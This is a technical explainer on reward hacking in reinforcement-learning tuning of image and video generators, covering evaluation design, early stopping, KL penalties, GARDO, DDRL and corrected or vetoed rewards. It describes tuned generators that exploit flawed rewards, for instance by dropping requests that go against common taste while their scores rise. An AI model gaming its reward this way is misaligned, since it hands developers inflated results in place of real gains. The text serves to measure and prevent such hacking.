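The developer should set aside the test prompts before training. *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns against judging generators on a single subset of data, so the test set includes 1,000 ordinary user requests, 300 long and difficult ones, and 200 that ask for things that go against common taste, such as blur, gloom or a frightened face. Another 200 prompts serve only to choose which saved version of the model to test, because choosing it on the test prompts would inflate the result.

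The tuned and untuned models then generate images for every prompt with the same starting noise and sampling settings. GPT-5.4 writes a new checklist for each prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash checks the images against it. Each image generator also produces eight images for each of 100 prompts to show whether variety has fallen. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for such tests, measures faithfulness, variety and realism together, which makes it harder to overlook a loss in any one.

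To find unrequested styles, the developer has a VLM describe the lighting, colors, medium and lettering in 500 pictures from each model, without showing it the prompts. The developer then looks for descriptions that have become more common and counts them again in pictures from fresh prompts, because a few of the increases will be due to chance.

Finally, people compare 800 pairs of pictures without knowing which model made which. They judge separately which picture looks better and which one matches the prompt better. Comparing 800 pairs gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 percent.

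The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Measure | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 score, used in training | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Checklist used in training | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| New checklist, ordinary prompts | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| New checklist, difficult prompts | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Requests against common taste carried out | 71% | 48% |
| Average similarity of eight pictures for one prompt | 0.62 | 0.74 |
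| Evening light that nobody requested | 6% | 31% |
| People's choice for looks | 41% | 59% |
| People's choice for agreement with the prompt | 51% | 49% |

The improvement in looks is real, since chance would move the human result by only about 3.5 points either way. Most of the improvement in faithfulness is not real, because a gain of seven points on the training checklist shrank to two with new questions and a new judge, and people noticed no difference. The model has hacked its reward on requests that go against common taste, because it now carries out far fewer of them while its score has risen.

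The developer can also check how much of the gain in looks comes from the evening light. If the tuned model won 75 percent of the comparisons in which it had added that light and 52 percent of the others, most of its advantage would come from the light. The developer could then add "in evening light" to the untuned model's prompts and see whether people liked those pictures as much as the tuned model's.

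## Can limits on training prevent reward hacking?

A developer who cannot fix a flawed reward can still limit how far the generator is trained on it. The simplest way is to stop training early. Other methods penalize the generator for drifting from its reference model, or keep training it on good pictures while it learns from the reward. Most of these limits reduced hacking in published tests, but they usually slowed training or restricted what the generator could learn.

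### When to stop

Early stopping means keeping a version of the generator from before its pictures got worse. The training reward can't identify that version because it keeps rising even as the pictures get worse. Black and colleagues and the developers of AlignProp relied on looking at the pictures instead. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize this approach as hard to do at scale in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*.

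Some measurements taken during training can warn of reward hacking. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tuned video generators and tracked the diffusion loss, the network's error in removing noise from ordinary training examples. When that loss had risen by more than 10 percent, most of the output was hacked. A steep rise in the reward or a sharp drop in its spread can also be a warning. But real learning can also raise the reward steeply, and Ye and colleagues say they have not found a reliable automatic test for hacking.

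Even a perfect stopping signal would only pick the best point in a training run, without changing what the run teaches the model. When Ban and colleagues tuned Ideogram 4 on a preference reward, the best of five saved versions still lost to the untuned model, so stopping at any of those points would have been too late. Outputs also start to get worse at different times for different prompts, so a single stopping point that prevents damage on some prompts gives up further gains on others.

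### The KL penalty in practice

A KL penalty changes the direction of training by making some high-scoring pictures too costly. Liu and colleagues conclude from their Flow-GRPO training curves that this is not equivalent to early stopping, because a run with a penalty can reach the same reward with better pictures. The table compares their runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with DeQA (technical quality) and ImageReward as held-out measures:

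| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untuned model | | 0.63 / 0.59 / 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text reader | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text reader | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the two prompt-checking rewards, the penalty prevented nearly all the measured damage and lowered the score on the trained task by at most one point. With PickScore, it hardly changed the scores but prevented the loss of variety. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training takes longer with the penalty and that hacking still occurs on some prompts.

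The KL penalty can also preserve qualities the reward doesn't measure, such as whether an image matches its prompt. *PRDP* (2024) describes training with 45 animal names as prompts and the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, which scores images without using the prompt. DDPO without a penalty produced similar images for every animal, while PRDP, a method with a built-in KL penalty, kept the images matched to their prompts. The two methods differ in other ways, but the result makes sense because the reference model rarely draws a cat for the prompt "horse", and a model that often did so would incur a large penalty.

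The cost in speed can be large. He and colleagues tuned the same model for 2,000 steps on GenEval and reached 0.94 without a penalty but only 0.81 with one (β = 0.01). They also varied the penalty in their counting test, which trained the model on one to nine objects:

| Penalty | One to nine objects | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| untuned model | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
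| β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| none | 77% | 28% | 15% |

The stronger penalty held back learning on all the numbers. The weaker one slowed learning on the trained numbers but made almost no difference for ten and eleven, so a penalty doesn't always prevent a generator from learning things its reference model can't do.

Making the penalty stronger eventually stops helping. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties by saving each model when it first reached a given score, with three runs per setting. The baseline was RAM, a fast method that trains a generator on its own pictures, weighted by reward. At a GenEval score of 0.95, the variety of pictures for one prompt had fallen from 0.302 to 0.163 with a penalty strength of β = 1, and to 0.184 with β = 3. With β = 4, training no longer reached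 0.95 in all three runs. Even at β = 3, the strongest usable penalty, the model lost about 39 percent of its original variety.

Passaro and colleagues blame the way developers estimate the penalty, which compares the velocities that the two networks predict and not the pictures they make. They kept that penalty but added a bonus for each picture x:

bonus(x) = (average distance from x to the generator's other pictures) − (average distance from x to the reference model's pictures)

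The bonus's first term rewards pictures that differ from the generator's other output, and its second penalizes pictures that differ from the reference model's. A near-copy at an average distance of 2 from the generator's other pictures and 5 from the reference pictures gets −3, while a more distinctive picture at a distance of 5 from both gets 0. At the same GenEval score, variety was 0.200 with the bonus and 0.218 with a version that only rewarded differences. Each training step took 3 to 9 percent longer. Nobody compared the pictures by eye, but because the models were matched on GenEval score, this is better evidence on variety than most comparisons in this field.

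*iADD* (2026) also compares methods at equal reward and at equal diversity. A KL penalty reduced reward exploitation there too, but it balanced reward and diversity less well than iADD's own method did without a penalty.

### GARDO penalizes only suspicious pictures

He et al. argue that most pictures don't need a penalty, because a high score is harmless when it is warranted. Their method, GARDO, uses two auxiliary scorers, the LAION predictor and ImageReward, to try to identify pictures whose high scores are unwarranted. Neither scorer supplies the training reward.

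The program makes a group of pictures for a prompt, 24 in their experiments, and ranks them separately by each score. A picture's win rate, w, is the number of other pictures it beats divided by the size of the group. Its suspicion score is

U = w(training reward) − average of w over the auxiliary scorers

Using ranks avoids the problem that the scores have different scales. Suppose the reward is for legible lettering, and three of the 24 pictures of a toy shop sign do as follows (the numbers are invented):

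| Picture | Beaten on lettering | Beaten on LAION predictor | Beaten on ImageReward | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge crisp letters, smeared street | 22 | 3 | 5 | (22 − 4) / 24 = 0.75 |
| Clear sign, good street | 20 | 14 | 14 | (20 − 14) / 24 = 0.25 |
| Garbled sign, beautiful street | 4 | 22 | 20 | (4 − 21) / 24 = −0.71 |

GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the top tenth by U, or about two pictures per group. The smeared street would probably be one of them. The other two example pictures get no penalty, and the garbled sign doesn't need one because its low lettering score already counts against it.

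The program adjusts the penalized share when the average U moves outside its recent range. As He and colleagues define it, this adjustment can respond only to ties between pictures. Without ties, win rates within any group have the same average for every scorer, so the average U is always zero.

GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the measured drift passes a threshold, and at least every 100 training steps. This keeps an old reference from holding back further progress, but it also means that the penalty limits drift between replacements and not the total drift.

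Finally, GARDO encourages variety among good pictures. A separate network, DINOv3, measures each picture's distance to its nearest neighbor in the group, and GARDO multiplies the picture's advantage by that distance. It does this only when the advantage is positive, so bad pictures aren't rewarded for being unusual. An advantage of 1.2 becomes 0.36 for a distinctive picture at a distance of 0.3, but 0.06 for a near-copy at a distance of 0.05.

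The results below cover two training methods. HPSv3 is a held-out measure, and variety is the average DINOv3 distance between pictures for the same prompt. In the first two groups, the runs with a KL penalty on every picture also left out division by the standard deviation, which slightly reduced hacking on its own.

| Reward and method | Steps | Limit | Score on the trained task | HPSv3 | Variety |
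|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untuned model | | | 0.58 text, 0.63 GenEval | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text reader, Flow-GRPO | 600 | none | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| | 600 | KL on every picture | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| | 600 | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GenEval, Flow-GRPO | 2,000 | none | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| | 2,000 | KL on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| | 2,000 | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |
| GenEval, DiffusionNFT | 400 | none | 0.94 | 5.66 | 11.8 |
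| | 400 | KL on every picture | 0.72 | 11.51 | 13.9 |
| | 1,200 | KL on every picture | 0.90 | 10.04 | 13.7 |
| | 400 | GARDO | 0.95 | 12.17 | 14.6 |

GARDO learned about as fast as training without a limit, and its pictures scored much better on HPSv3. The most impressive result was with DiffusionNFT, where GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval in 400 steps, while the KL run was still at 0.90 after 1,200. But that model lost a third of the original variety. With Flow-GRPO on GenEval, the HPSv3 score ended slightly below the untuned model's, so GARDO reduced the hacking there but did not clearly eliminate it.

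GARDO uses DINOv3 both to encourage variety and to measure it, so its variety score of 25.0 is partly circular. HPSv3 is a more independent measure, although it was trained on some of the same votes as ImageReward. The GARDO paper reports no human comparison.

GARDO also depends on the auxiliary scorers disagreeing with the reward. Suppose the reward is HPSv2, and an oversaturated picture outscores 22 others on HPSv2, 21 on the LAION predictor and 23 on ImageReward. Then U is zero, and the picture probably escapes the penalty. Such agreement is plausible, since Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS also raised the aesthetic predictor's score. When GARDO was tested by He and colleagues on FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward, it did better on unseen scores than both the untuned model and Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. GARDO can therefore help with a preference reward, but agreement between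 the three scorers is weak evidence that a picture is good.

### Anchoring to data instead of the model

Another weakness of the usual KL penalty is that it compares the tuned and reference networks' predictions on the tuned generator's own noisy images. Ye and colleagues argue that this comparison becomes unreliable as tuning produces stranger images, because the reference network hardly saw such inputs in training. Small differences at each step can also add up over a whole generation.

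In one test, researchers tuned Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's video generator, with a KL penalty ten times as strong as in their main runs. The measured KL divergence from the reference model leveled off, yet noisy textures still appeared later in training. A stable KL therefore does not guarantee clean output. The test doesn't establish that an unreliable reference model caused the textures, because the KL may have settled at a level that allowed that much damage.

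Their method, DDRL, keeps training the generator on a fixed set of good examples during reinforcement learning. In simplified form, it minimizes

(squared error in predicting the noise added to a data example) − A × ln(probability of the generator's own step)

where A is the usual advantage divided by β. The second term raises the reward, and the first is the loss from pre-training. The network must still be able to denoise known good examples, whatever new pictures the reward favors. DDRL also needs no copy of the reference model in memory.

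Minimizing the data loss corresponds to limiting KL(p_data ‖ p), with the data distribution first, whereas the usual penalty is KL(p ‖ p_ref). The order matters even if the data come from the reference model itself, so that p_data and p_ref are the same. With exact probabilities, two changes in the generator's output would cost:

| Change in how often the generator makes a picture | KL(p ‖ p_ref) | KL(p_data ‖ p) |
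|---|---|---|
| from one in a million to one in ten | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| from one in ten to one in a thousand | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The data-based measure penalizes the generator more for no longer making something it used to make, which protects variety. In theory, it is less effective at preventing strange new images. If DDRL does prevent them better, the reason must be that it estimates the penalty on examples where the network's predictions are reliable. Ye and colleagues prove that their full objective has the same kind of optimum as ordinary KL-regularized training, but their practical version omits a reward transformation used in the proof.

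In an unusually large human evaluation of DDRL, fifteen researchers cast about 9,600 votes on pairs of videos without knowing which method had made each one. The tests covered two sizes of Cosmos2.5, two reward models, and generation from text or from a starting image. Each setting compared DDRL with the untuned model, Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty, and DanceGRPO without one.

DDRL won more votes than it lost in all 24 comparisons, by 3.1 to 22.9 percentage points. With roughly 400 votes in each comparison, the smallest leads could be due to chance, but such a consistent result is very unlikely to be. DanceGRPO often had the higher reward. In one setting, its reward was 0.715 and DDRL's was 0.604, but DDRL led the vote by 10.5 points. Ye and colleagues had already shortened the training to reduce hacking in the other methods, after longer runs produced videos that people liked less than the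 untuned model's.

The evidence for images is narrower. Ye and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, using images from the untuned model as the data. Text accuracy rose from 0.566 to 0.823 with DDRL and to 0.845 with Flow-GRPO, but human voters preferred DDRL by 22.1 points. Flow-GRPO's images tended to be simpler, with large captions in the center. Both methods were meant to preserve the same model's output, so information from real photographs can't explain the difference. But the methods also used the prompt differently during training, their accuracies were not quite equal, and no vote compared DDRL with the untuned model.

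### Limits without an anchor

TDPO-R, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same 2024 paper that criticized early stopping, tries to reduce hacking without tying the generator to a reference model or to data. DDPO gives every denoising step credit for the final score. TDPO-R trains a small network, called a critic, to predict the final score from each intermediate picture, and rewards the step with

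(score of the finished picture) − (critic's prediction at that step)

If the critic predicts 0.26 for a half-finished picture of a lighthouse and the finished picture scores 0.30, that step's reward is 0.04. The generator and the critic both update after each denoising step instead of after a large batch.

The "R" stands for resets. At regular intervals, the program assigns new random values to the critic's active neurons, the ones that respond to the current pictures, to keep the critic from relying too heavily on what it learned early in training. Resetting the inactive neurons made hacking worse, which surprised the team because earlier research had found such resets helpful. They suggest that inactive neurons limit overfitting, but their experiments don't establish that this is the reason.

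The evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Zhang and colleagues tuned on one score and checked with another, such as the LAION predictor for training and ImageReward for testing. For the same gain in the training score, TDPO-R did better on the second score than DDPO and AlignProp. In one test, the resets also worked better than a KL penalty. The team judged hacking by these scores and by sample pictures, without a user study, and several of the scores share CLIP's representation of images. The critic also learned only from the training reward, so it had no independent measure of picture quality.

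Flow-GRPO's clipping, which discourages large changes in one update, is another limit of this kind. Liu, He and Li describe how the average ratio of new to old probability falls below 1 as training goes on. If the clipping limits are 0.9 and 1.1 but the average ratio is 0.8, a step with a ratio of 0.88 is already 10 percent above average, yet it is still far from the upper limit, so clipping does little to restrain it. A method called GRPO-Guard addresses this problem by dividing each ratio by the average, which centers the limits again.

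### The same price for good and bad changes

These methods can supply information that the reward lacks only if they get it from another source. GARDO uses auxiliary scorers, and He and colleagues name this dependence as its main limitation. DDRL can use real examples. A KL penalty preserves the reference model's behavior, including its faults, and Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that their added bonus does the same.

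If the reference model draws the toy bear with a third arm in a tenth of its pictures, and the reward ignores the extra arm, then a strong KL penalty or early stopping will keep the rate near a tenth, because neither method trains the model to remove the arm.

The penalty also can't distinguish learning from hacking. Suppose tuning raises the share of pictures with a cup correctly placed to the left of an umbrella from 16 to 94 percent. If all else stays in proportion, the KL divergence is

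0.94 ln(0.94 / 0.16) + 0.06 ln(0.06 / 0.84) ≈ 1.51

If tuning instead raises the share of pictures with a smeared background from 16 to 94 percent, the KL divergence is also 1.51. A penalty strong enough to prevent the smearing would penalize the correct placement just as much, so only the reward could make tuning favor one change over the other.

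## Can a better reward prevent hacking?

A better reward would score an image with the hack below one without it, so tuning would not favor the hack. No single score covers everything people want, so developers usually combine several and hope that each will detect faults the others miss. This only works if at least one score detects the fault and has enough weight to change which image ranks higher.

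### What happens when scores are added

The usual method is to take a weighted sum of each picture's scores and compare it with the average for its group. Ban and colleagues explain in *Arena-T2I Hard* that the score that varies most within the group then dominates the result, and that weights that correct for this are hard to find.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each score within the group first and only then add them. For two scores, the advantage becomes

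A = w₁ (R₁ − group mean of R₁) / (group standard deviation of R₁) + w₂ (R₂ − group mean of R₂) / (group standard deviation of R₂)

Suppose a generator draws four pictures for the prompt that asks for a lighthouse with a rowing boat, and both weights are 1. With invented scores, the two methods give these advantages:

| Picture | Preference score | Checklist score | Advantage from the plain sum | Advantage after separate normalization |
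|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with the boat | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.83 | −0.26 |
| Lovely, with the boat | 0.86 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 1.63 |
| Lovely, no boat | 0.88 | 0.6 | −0.83 | 0.26 |
| Plain, no boat | 0.82 | 0.6 | −1.14 | −1.63 |

The checklist scores differ much more than the scores for looks, so simply adding them mostly rewards drawing the boat. Normalizing each score separately gives looks equal weight, and training now favors the lovely picture without the boat over the plain one with it. HPSv3 scores often differ by whole points, so simply adding those to the checklist scores would mostly reward looks instead.

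Separate normalization also preserves information that the plain sum loses. Suppose the reward consists of two pass-or-fail checks, and one picture in a group of two fails both. The plain sum gives the other picture the same advantage whether it passes one check or two, while Liu and colleagues' method gives it twice the advantage for passing both as for passing one. But normalization cannot resolve a direct conflict, because the two normalized scores cancel if one check passes exactly the pictures that the other fails. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on language models, in tasks such as mathematics and coding.

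Ban and colleagues tuned the image generator FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and their checklist together. On held-out prompts, faithfulness rose 10.5 percent and PickScore rose 3.5 percent. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by 6.8 percent and lowered PickScore by 2.5 percent. On the difficult prompts of their benchmark, the share of questions passed rose from 0.446 to 0.529 for FLUX.1-dev and from 0.328 to 0.405 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

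Most of the improvement came from the choice of rewards, because simply adding them worked nearly as well as normalizing each one separately. When the team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium both ways, the judge preferred the separately normalized version in 51.3 percent of comparisons, which could easily be chance. On faithfulness alone, it preferred the plain sum 57.2 percent of the time. Those verdicts are less certain, since a program had to extract them from the judge's written reasoning and often failed, but they are consistent with the lighthouse example. Separate normalization probably gave PickScore more influence and the checklist less.

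Weights can also fail when one reward is much easier to raise than another. Liu and colleagues found that their models often optimized the easy reward whatever its weight. A stricter solution counts the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. In the lighthouse example, beauty would count only if the boat was there. In Liu and colleagues' language tasks, using a threshold protected the more important goal better than a larger weight did.

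### More scores with the same taste

Combining reward scores helps little if they share the same faults, because averaging reduces the errors specific to each score but keeps the biases they have in common. Ban and colleagues tested this with a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. After tuning on this sum, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium won only 38.2 percent of comparisons with its untuned version, and FLUX.1-dev won 51.0 percent.

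Even a wider mixture of rewards can fail. In their later work on FLUX.2, Ban and colleagues tried a recipe published with DiffusionNFT that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and adds GenEval's detector and a text reader in some stages. The tuned model beat the untuned one in 29.0 percent of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 39.6 percent of those judged by GPT-5.4. The recipe's checks based on the prompt covered only objects and lettering, and they ran on separate sets of prompts written for those skills.

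Checklists could in principle also replace the preference reward. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues replaced PickScore with questions about qualities such as lighting, composition and color harmony. The resulting model was about as good as the one trained on PickScore and the original checklist, winning 48.3 percent of comparisons against it. However, the questions took roughly ten times as much computation. A fixed list of 15 general questions, such as whether the key objects are present, did slightly worse at 46.6 percent.

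### Calibrating a score before using it

Another approach is to correct a score before training on it. An early example is TextNorm, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024. It scores a picture against its own prompt and against similar prompts with different meanings. If r₀ is the score for the real prompt and r₁, r₂ and so on are those for the alternatives, the corrected score is

exp(r₀/τ) / [exp(r₀/τ) + exp(r₁/τ) + exp(r₂/τ) + …]

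where τ controls how much small differences matter. Suppose the prompt is "two dogs", the only alternative is "three dogs", and τ is 0.01. Two pictures both score 0.22 for the real prompt, but the first scores 0.21 for the alternative and the second 0.23. Their corrected scores are 0.73 and 0.27, so the correction separates pictures that the original score could not.

This also explains why the method should reduce the advantage of attractive pictures. If attractive light adds 0.03 to a picture's score for every prompt, the addition cancels out. For the same reason, TextNorm cannot penalize a defect that lowers the score equally for every prompt, such as an extra leg.

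Kim and colleagues also combined the corrected scores of PickScore and ImageReward, in some cases subtracting a penalty when the two disagreed. On prompts that specify a number of objects, this raised the chance of scoring a matching picture above a non-matching one to 0.807, from 0.731 for PickScore alone. The alternatives must be worded much like the prompt but mean something different. Across the whole benchmark, random alternatives lowered PickScore's result from 0.764 to 0.641, while those written by a language model raised it to 0.780. When people compared how well pictures matched their prompts, generators tuned on the corrected scores won twice as often as those tuned on the original scores.

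CaPO, a 2025 method by Kyungmin Lee and colleagues, puts different scores on a common scale by converting each one into the picture's expected win rate against pictures from the untuned model. It also selects training pairs using the Pareto frontier, the set of pictures that no other picture equals or beats on every score.

Ba and colleagues use such frontiers as training targets. The untuned generator first draws 50 pictures for each prompt, and the program finds those on the frontier. During training, a method called optimal transport matches new pictures that fall short of the frontier with points on it, and the update moves the pictures' scores closer to those points. For example, if a picture scores 5 on each of two rewards and the frontier contains pictures at (6, 8) and (8, 6), training moves its scores toward those combinations.

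GPT-4o also checks the output at intervals for early signs of damage. When it finds some, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier saved version. Once only strong rewards remain, the targets come from the generator's latest pictures, so the targets can rise as the generator improves.

Ba and colleagues blame hacking on earlier methods that minimize C − R, where R is the reward and C is the same target for every prompt. But C is constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The more important difference is that the earlier loss keeps falling as the score rises, while their first stage trains only toward scores that the untuned generator has already reached on the same prompt.

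The experiments started with four rewards and ended with two, ICT and HP. The tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo beat the original on both of these for 48.0 percent of prompts, compared with 36.2 percent for the best alternative. It beat the original on all four rewards for only 17.1 percent of prompts, and on CLIP alone it won less than half the time. Ten people preferred its pictures to the original's in 76 percent of comparisons, and to those of six other tuned versions in 61 to 80 percent. The smallest lead was over a version tuned on HP alone, so some of the benefit probably came from choosing a good reward. The experiments used only one base model.

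### A reward for spotting artifacts

None of these methods can add a signal that all the scores lack. For artifacts, Hong and colleagues built a separate reward, ArtifactReward, from about 200 labeled pictures. They did not retrain a network. Instead, they asked an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and searched for the best wording of the question. In each round, a program collects pictures that the current wording misjudges, a language model suggests why and rewrites the question, and the most accurate versions go on to the next round. One final version names faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is

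P(no) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

so a picture scores high when the model is confident that it has no artifacts.

Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS and tuned both sizes of Janus-Pro again, with GPT-4o grading the pictures on WISE:

| Janus-Pro version | Agreement with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
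| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

Realism rose sharply in both models. The larger model's total finished above its untuned value of 0.469, whereas with HPS alone it had finished below.

Aesthetic grades fell in both, perhaps because the pictures lost some of the saturated color that HPS encourages. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to an object detector in the smaller model, realism rose from 0.410 to 0.555 and aesthetics from 0.440 to 0.507. Removing artifacts therefore doesn't have to lower aesthetic grades.

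ArtifactReward scored the flawed picture higher in 39 of the team's 202 artifact pairs, and longer or stronger tuning could exploit such errors. The WISE results are evidence against serious hacking in these runs, because GPT-4o graded the images but did not supply the reward. However, the grades come from an AI model rather than from people.

### Cancelling the reward for a known hack

Ban and colleagues' recipe for FLUX.2 is the most complete attempt so far to repair a reward. It combines the preference reward trained on Arena votes, the checklist of requested content, the second checklist for unwanted additions, and two detectors for the faults they found when they reviewed 205 failures.

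The second checklist applies only to prompts that a language model labels strict. A request for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for added details. Two members of the team labeled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the language model on 89.5 percent of them. The model missed 22 of the 122 prompts that they considered strict, so the checklist would not penalize unwanted additions to those.

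One detector checks whether a picture contains garbled or needlessly repeated text. The other compares the tuned and untuned models' pictures for the same prompt and judges which is more photorealistic. It runs only when the prompt names a style other than photography, and it compares each pair in both orders.

Ban and colleagues first normalize each of the three main rewards over the whole batch of 1,152 pictures. Unlike normalization within a group, this does not magnify tiny differences between nearly identical pictures. If z is the normalized preference reward and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the preference reward becomes

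z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

The program then adds z′ to the normalized checklist scores, all with equal weight. For a prompt that asks for a napkin with no lettering, and with invented numbers, the result might be:

| Picture | Preference, z | Gibberish found | Preference after the veto, z′ | Checklist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking, with gibberish | 1.8 | yes | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attractive, clean | 1.1 | no | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
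| Dull, with gibberish | −0.7 | yes | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Dull, clean | −0.7 | no | −0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

Without the veto, the striking picture would have scored 2.1 and come first. The veto removes the points that picture gained from its looks, but it adds no points to a dull picture for being clean. If every picture in a group contains gibberish, there is no clean one for the veto to favor.

An alternative is to give clean pictures a bonus. The next table compares the two versions on FLUX.2, along with the other steps in the recipe. It shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash judged each tuned model better than the untuned one on the 1,000 test prompts.

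| Training reward | With the Arena reward (%) | With PickScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| Preference and first checklist | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| Both checklists, second on every prompt | 60.5 | 52.0 |
| Both checklists, second on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 58.1 |
| The same, with detectors as a bonus | 52.6 | 41.9 |
| The same, with detectors as a veto | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| Average of the models with and without the veto | 66.0 | 62.6 |

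With the Arena reward, the bonus lowered the win rate to 0.526, compared with 0.635 for the veto. Ban and colleagues explain that a bonus gives the generator a new target to exploit. Normalization may also have contributed. If the team normalized the bonus like the other rewards and only 1 percent of pictures in a batch had a fault, each faulty picture would score about −10 on that term. A rare fault, or a false alarm, would then outweigh everything else in the picture.

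The detectors also need to account for whether a fault matters for the prompt. When the team applied the vetoes to every prompt, including those that asked for a photograph, the win rate fell from 63.5 to 55.9 percent with the Arena reward but hardly changed with PickScore.

The detectors did not raise the win rate even when used as a veto, but they seem to have changed which comparisons the model won. The share of wins due to clean lettering rose from 3 to 9 percent and the share due to faithfulness from 9 to 16 percent, while the model won less often through composition and style. This trade may still be worthwhile for users who are tired of gibberish lettering.

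### Averaging two models

The last step combines the models trained with and without the detectors. Training had left FLUX.2's original weights frozen and learned a small set of changes, Δ. The final model uses the average of the two sets:

Δ = ½ Δ₁ + ½ Δ₂

Averaging the two models needs no further training. It works partly because they often fail on different prompts. The model without detectors clearly lost to the untuned model on 204 prompts and the model with detectors on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92. Averaging may also weaken hacks directly, since it halves any change that only one model learned.

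Averaging two saved versions from the same run helped less than averaging models from two different recipes. With PickScore, the win rate was 56.1 percent instead of 62.6 percent. With the Arena reward, the gap was 1.6 points, which is within the uncertainty. The three Arena-reward models also scored similarly with GPT-5.4 as the judge, at 56.1, 56.7 and 57.2 percent.

The whole recipe raised FLUX.2's Arena score, which is based on public votes, by 69.3 points, far more than the uncertainty of about 14 points in each score. The model without detectors or averaging gained 57.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the preference reward and the checklists. The team trained Ideogram 4 without detectors because they saw no clear hacks, and its score rose from 1204 to 1223.5.

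These were new votes on new pictures, so they are much better evidence than the training reward. But the preference reward was trained on earlier votes from the same website, so a bias shared by the site's voters would look like an improvement here too. Some of the team, including the lead author, work for the company that runs Arena. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, Gemini still chose the final model over the original, but in only 60.1 percent of comparisons.

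Ban and colleagues tested two base models and ran each experiment with a single random seed, so small differences between versions of the recipe may not replicate. A detector also catches only a fault that someone has already noticed. A generator tuned again with the vetoes in place could learn to exploit another weakness in the reward, and the developers would have to look through its pictures and write another detector.

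### More votes, or corrected ones

A preference reward trained on more votes should have fewer accidental errors for tuning to exploit. To measure this, Ban and colleagues saved their Arena reward at several points during its single pass through the votes. They then tuned FLUX.2 with each version and both checklists:

| Votes used to train the preference reward | Wins against the untuned model (%) |
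|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7 |
| 100,000 | 60.7 |
| 500,000 | 61.1 |
| 5.6 million | 64.2 |

More votes helped, but most of the gain came from the first 100,000. With all the votes and no checklists, the win rate was 50.7 percent. Adding the checklists raised it by 13.5 points, compared with 10.5 points from using 560 times as many votes. More votes reduce random error, but the reward model also learns any taste that the voters consistently share.

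Correcting such a taste requires measuring it. Mannering and colleagues did this for the preference for attractive faces. If S is the original score and A is a separate network's rating of the face's attractiveness, the corrected score is

S′ = S + β₀A + β₁

They chose the two constants to minimize

‖S − S′‖² + λ I(A; S′)

The first term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. Suppose β₀ is −1.5 and β₁ is 0. A face with a score of 10.0 and an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 8.65, and one with a score of 9.2 and an attractiveness of 0.4 drops to 8.60, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.8 to 0.05.

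Mannering and colleagues set the correction's constants on 1,000 faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and tested them on another 9,000. The correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, the correlations after correction ranged from −0.01 to 0.11.

The correction suits prompts that don't mention looks. If a prompt asks for a beautiful face, attractiveness should still count, so a developer would need to switch the correction off. Ban and colleagues similarly switch off their photorealism detector when the prompt asks for a photograph.

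This experiment only adjusted the scores of finished pictures, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone tuned a generator on the adjusted scores. With a negative β₀, the generator could also raise its reward by exploiting the attractiveness rater's errors, for example by drawing faces that people find attractive but the rater scores low.
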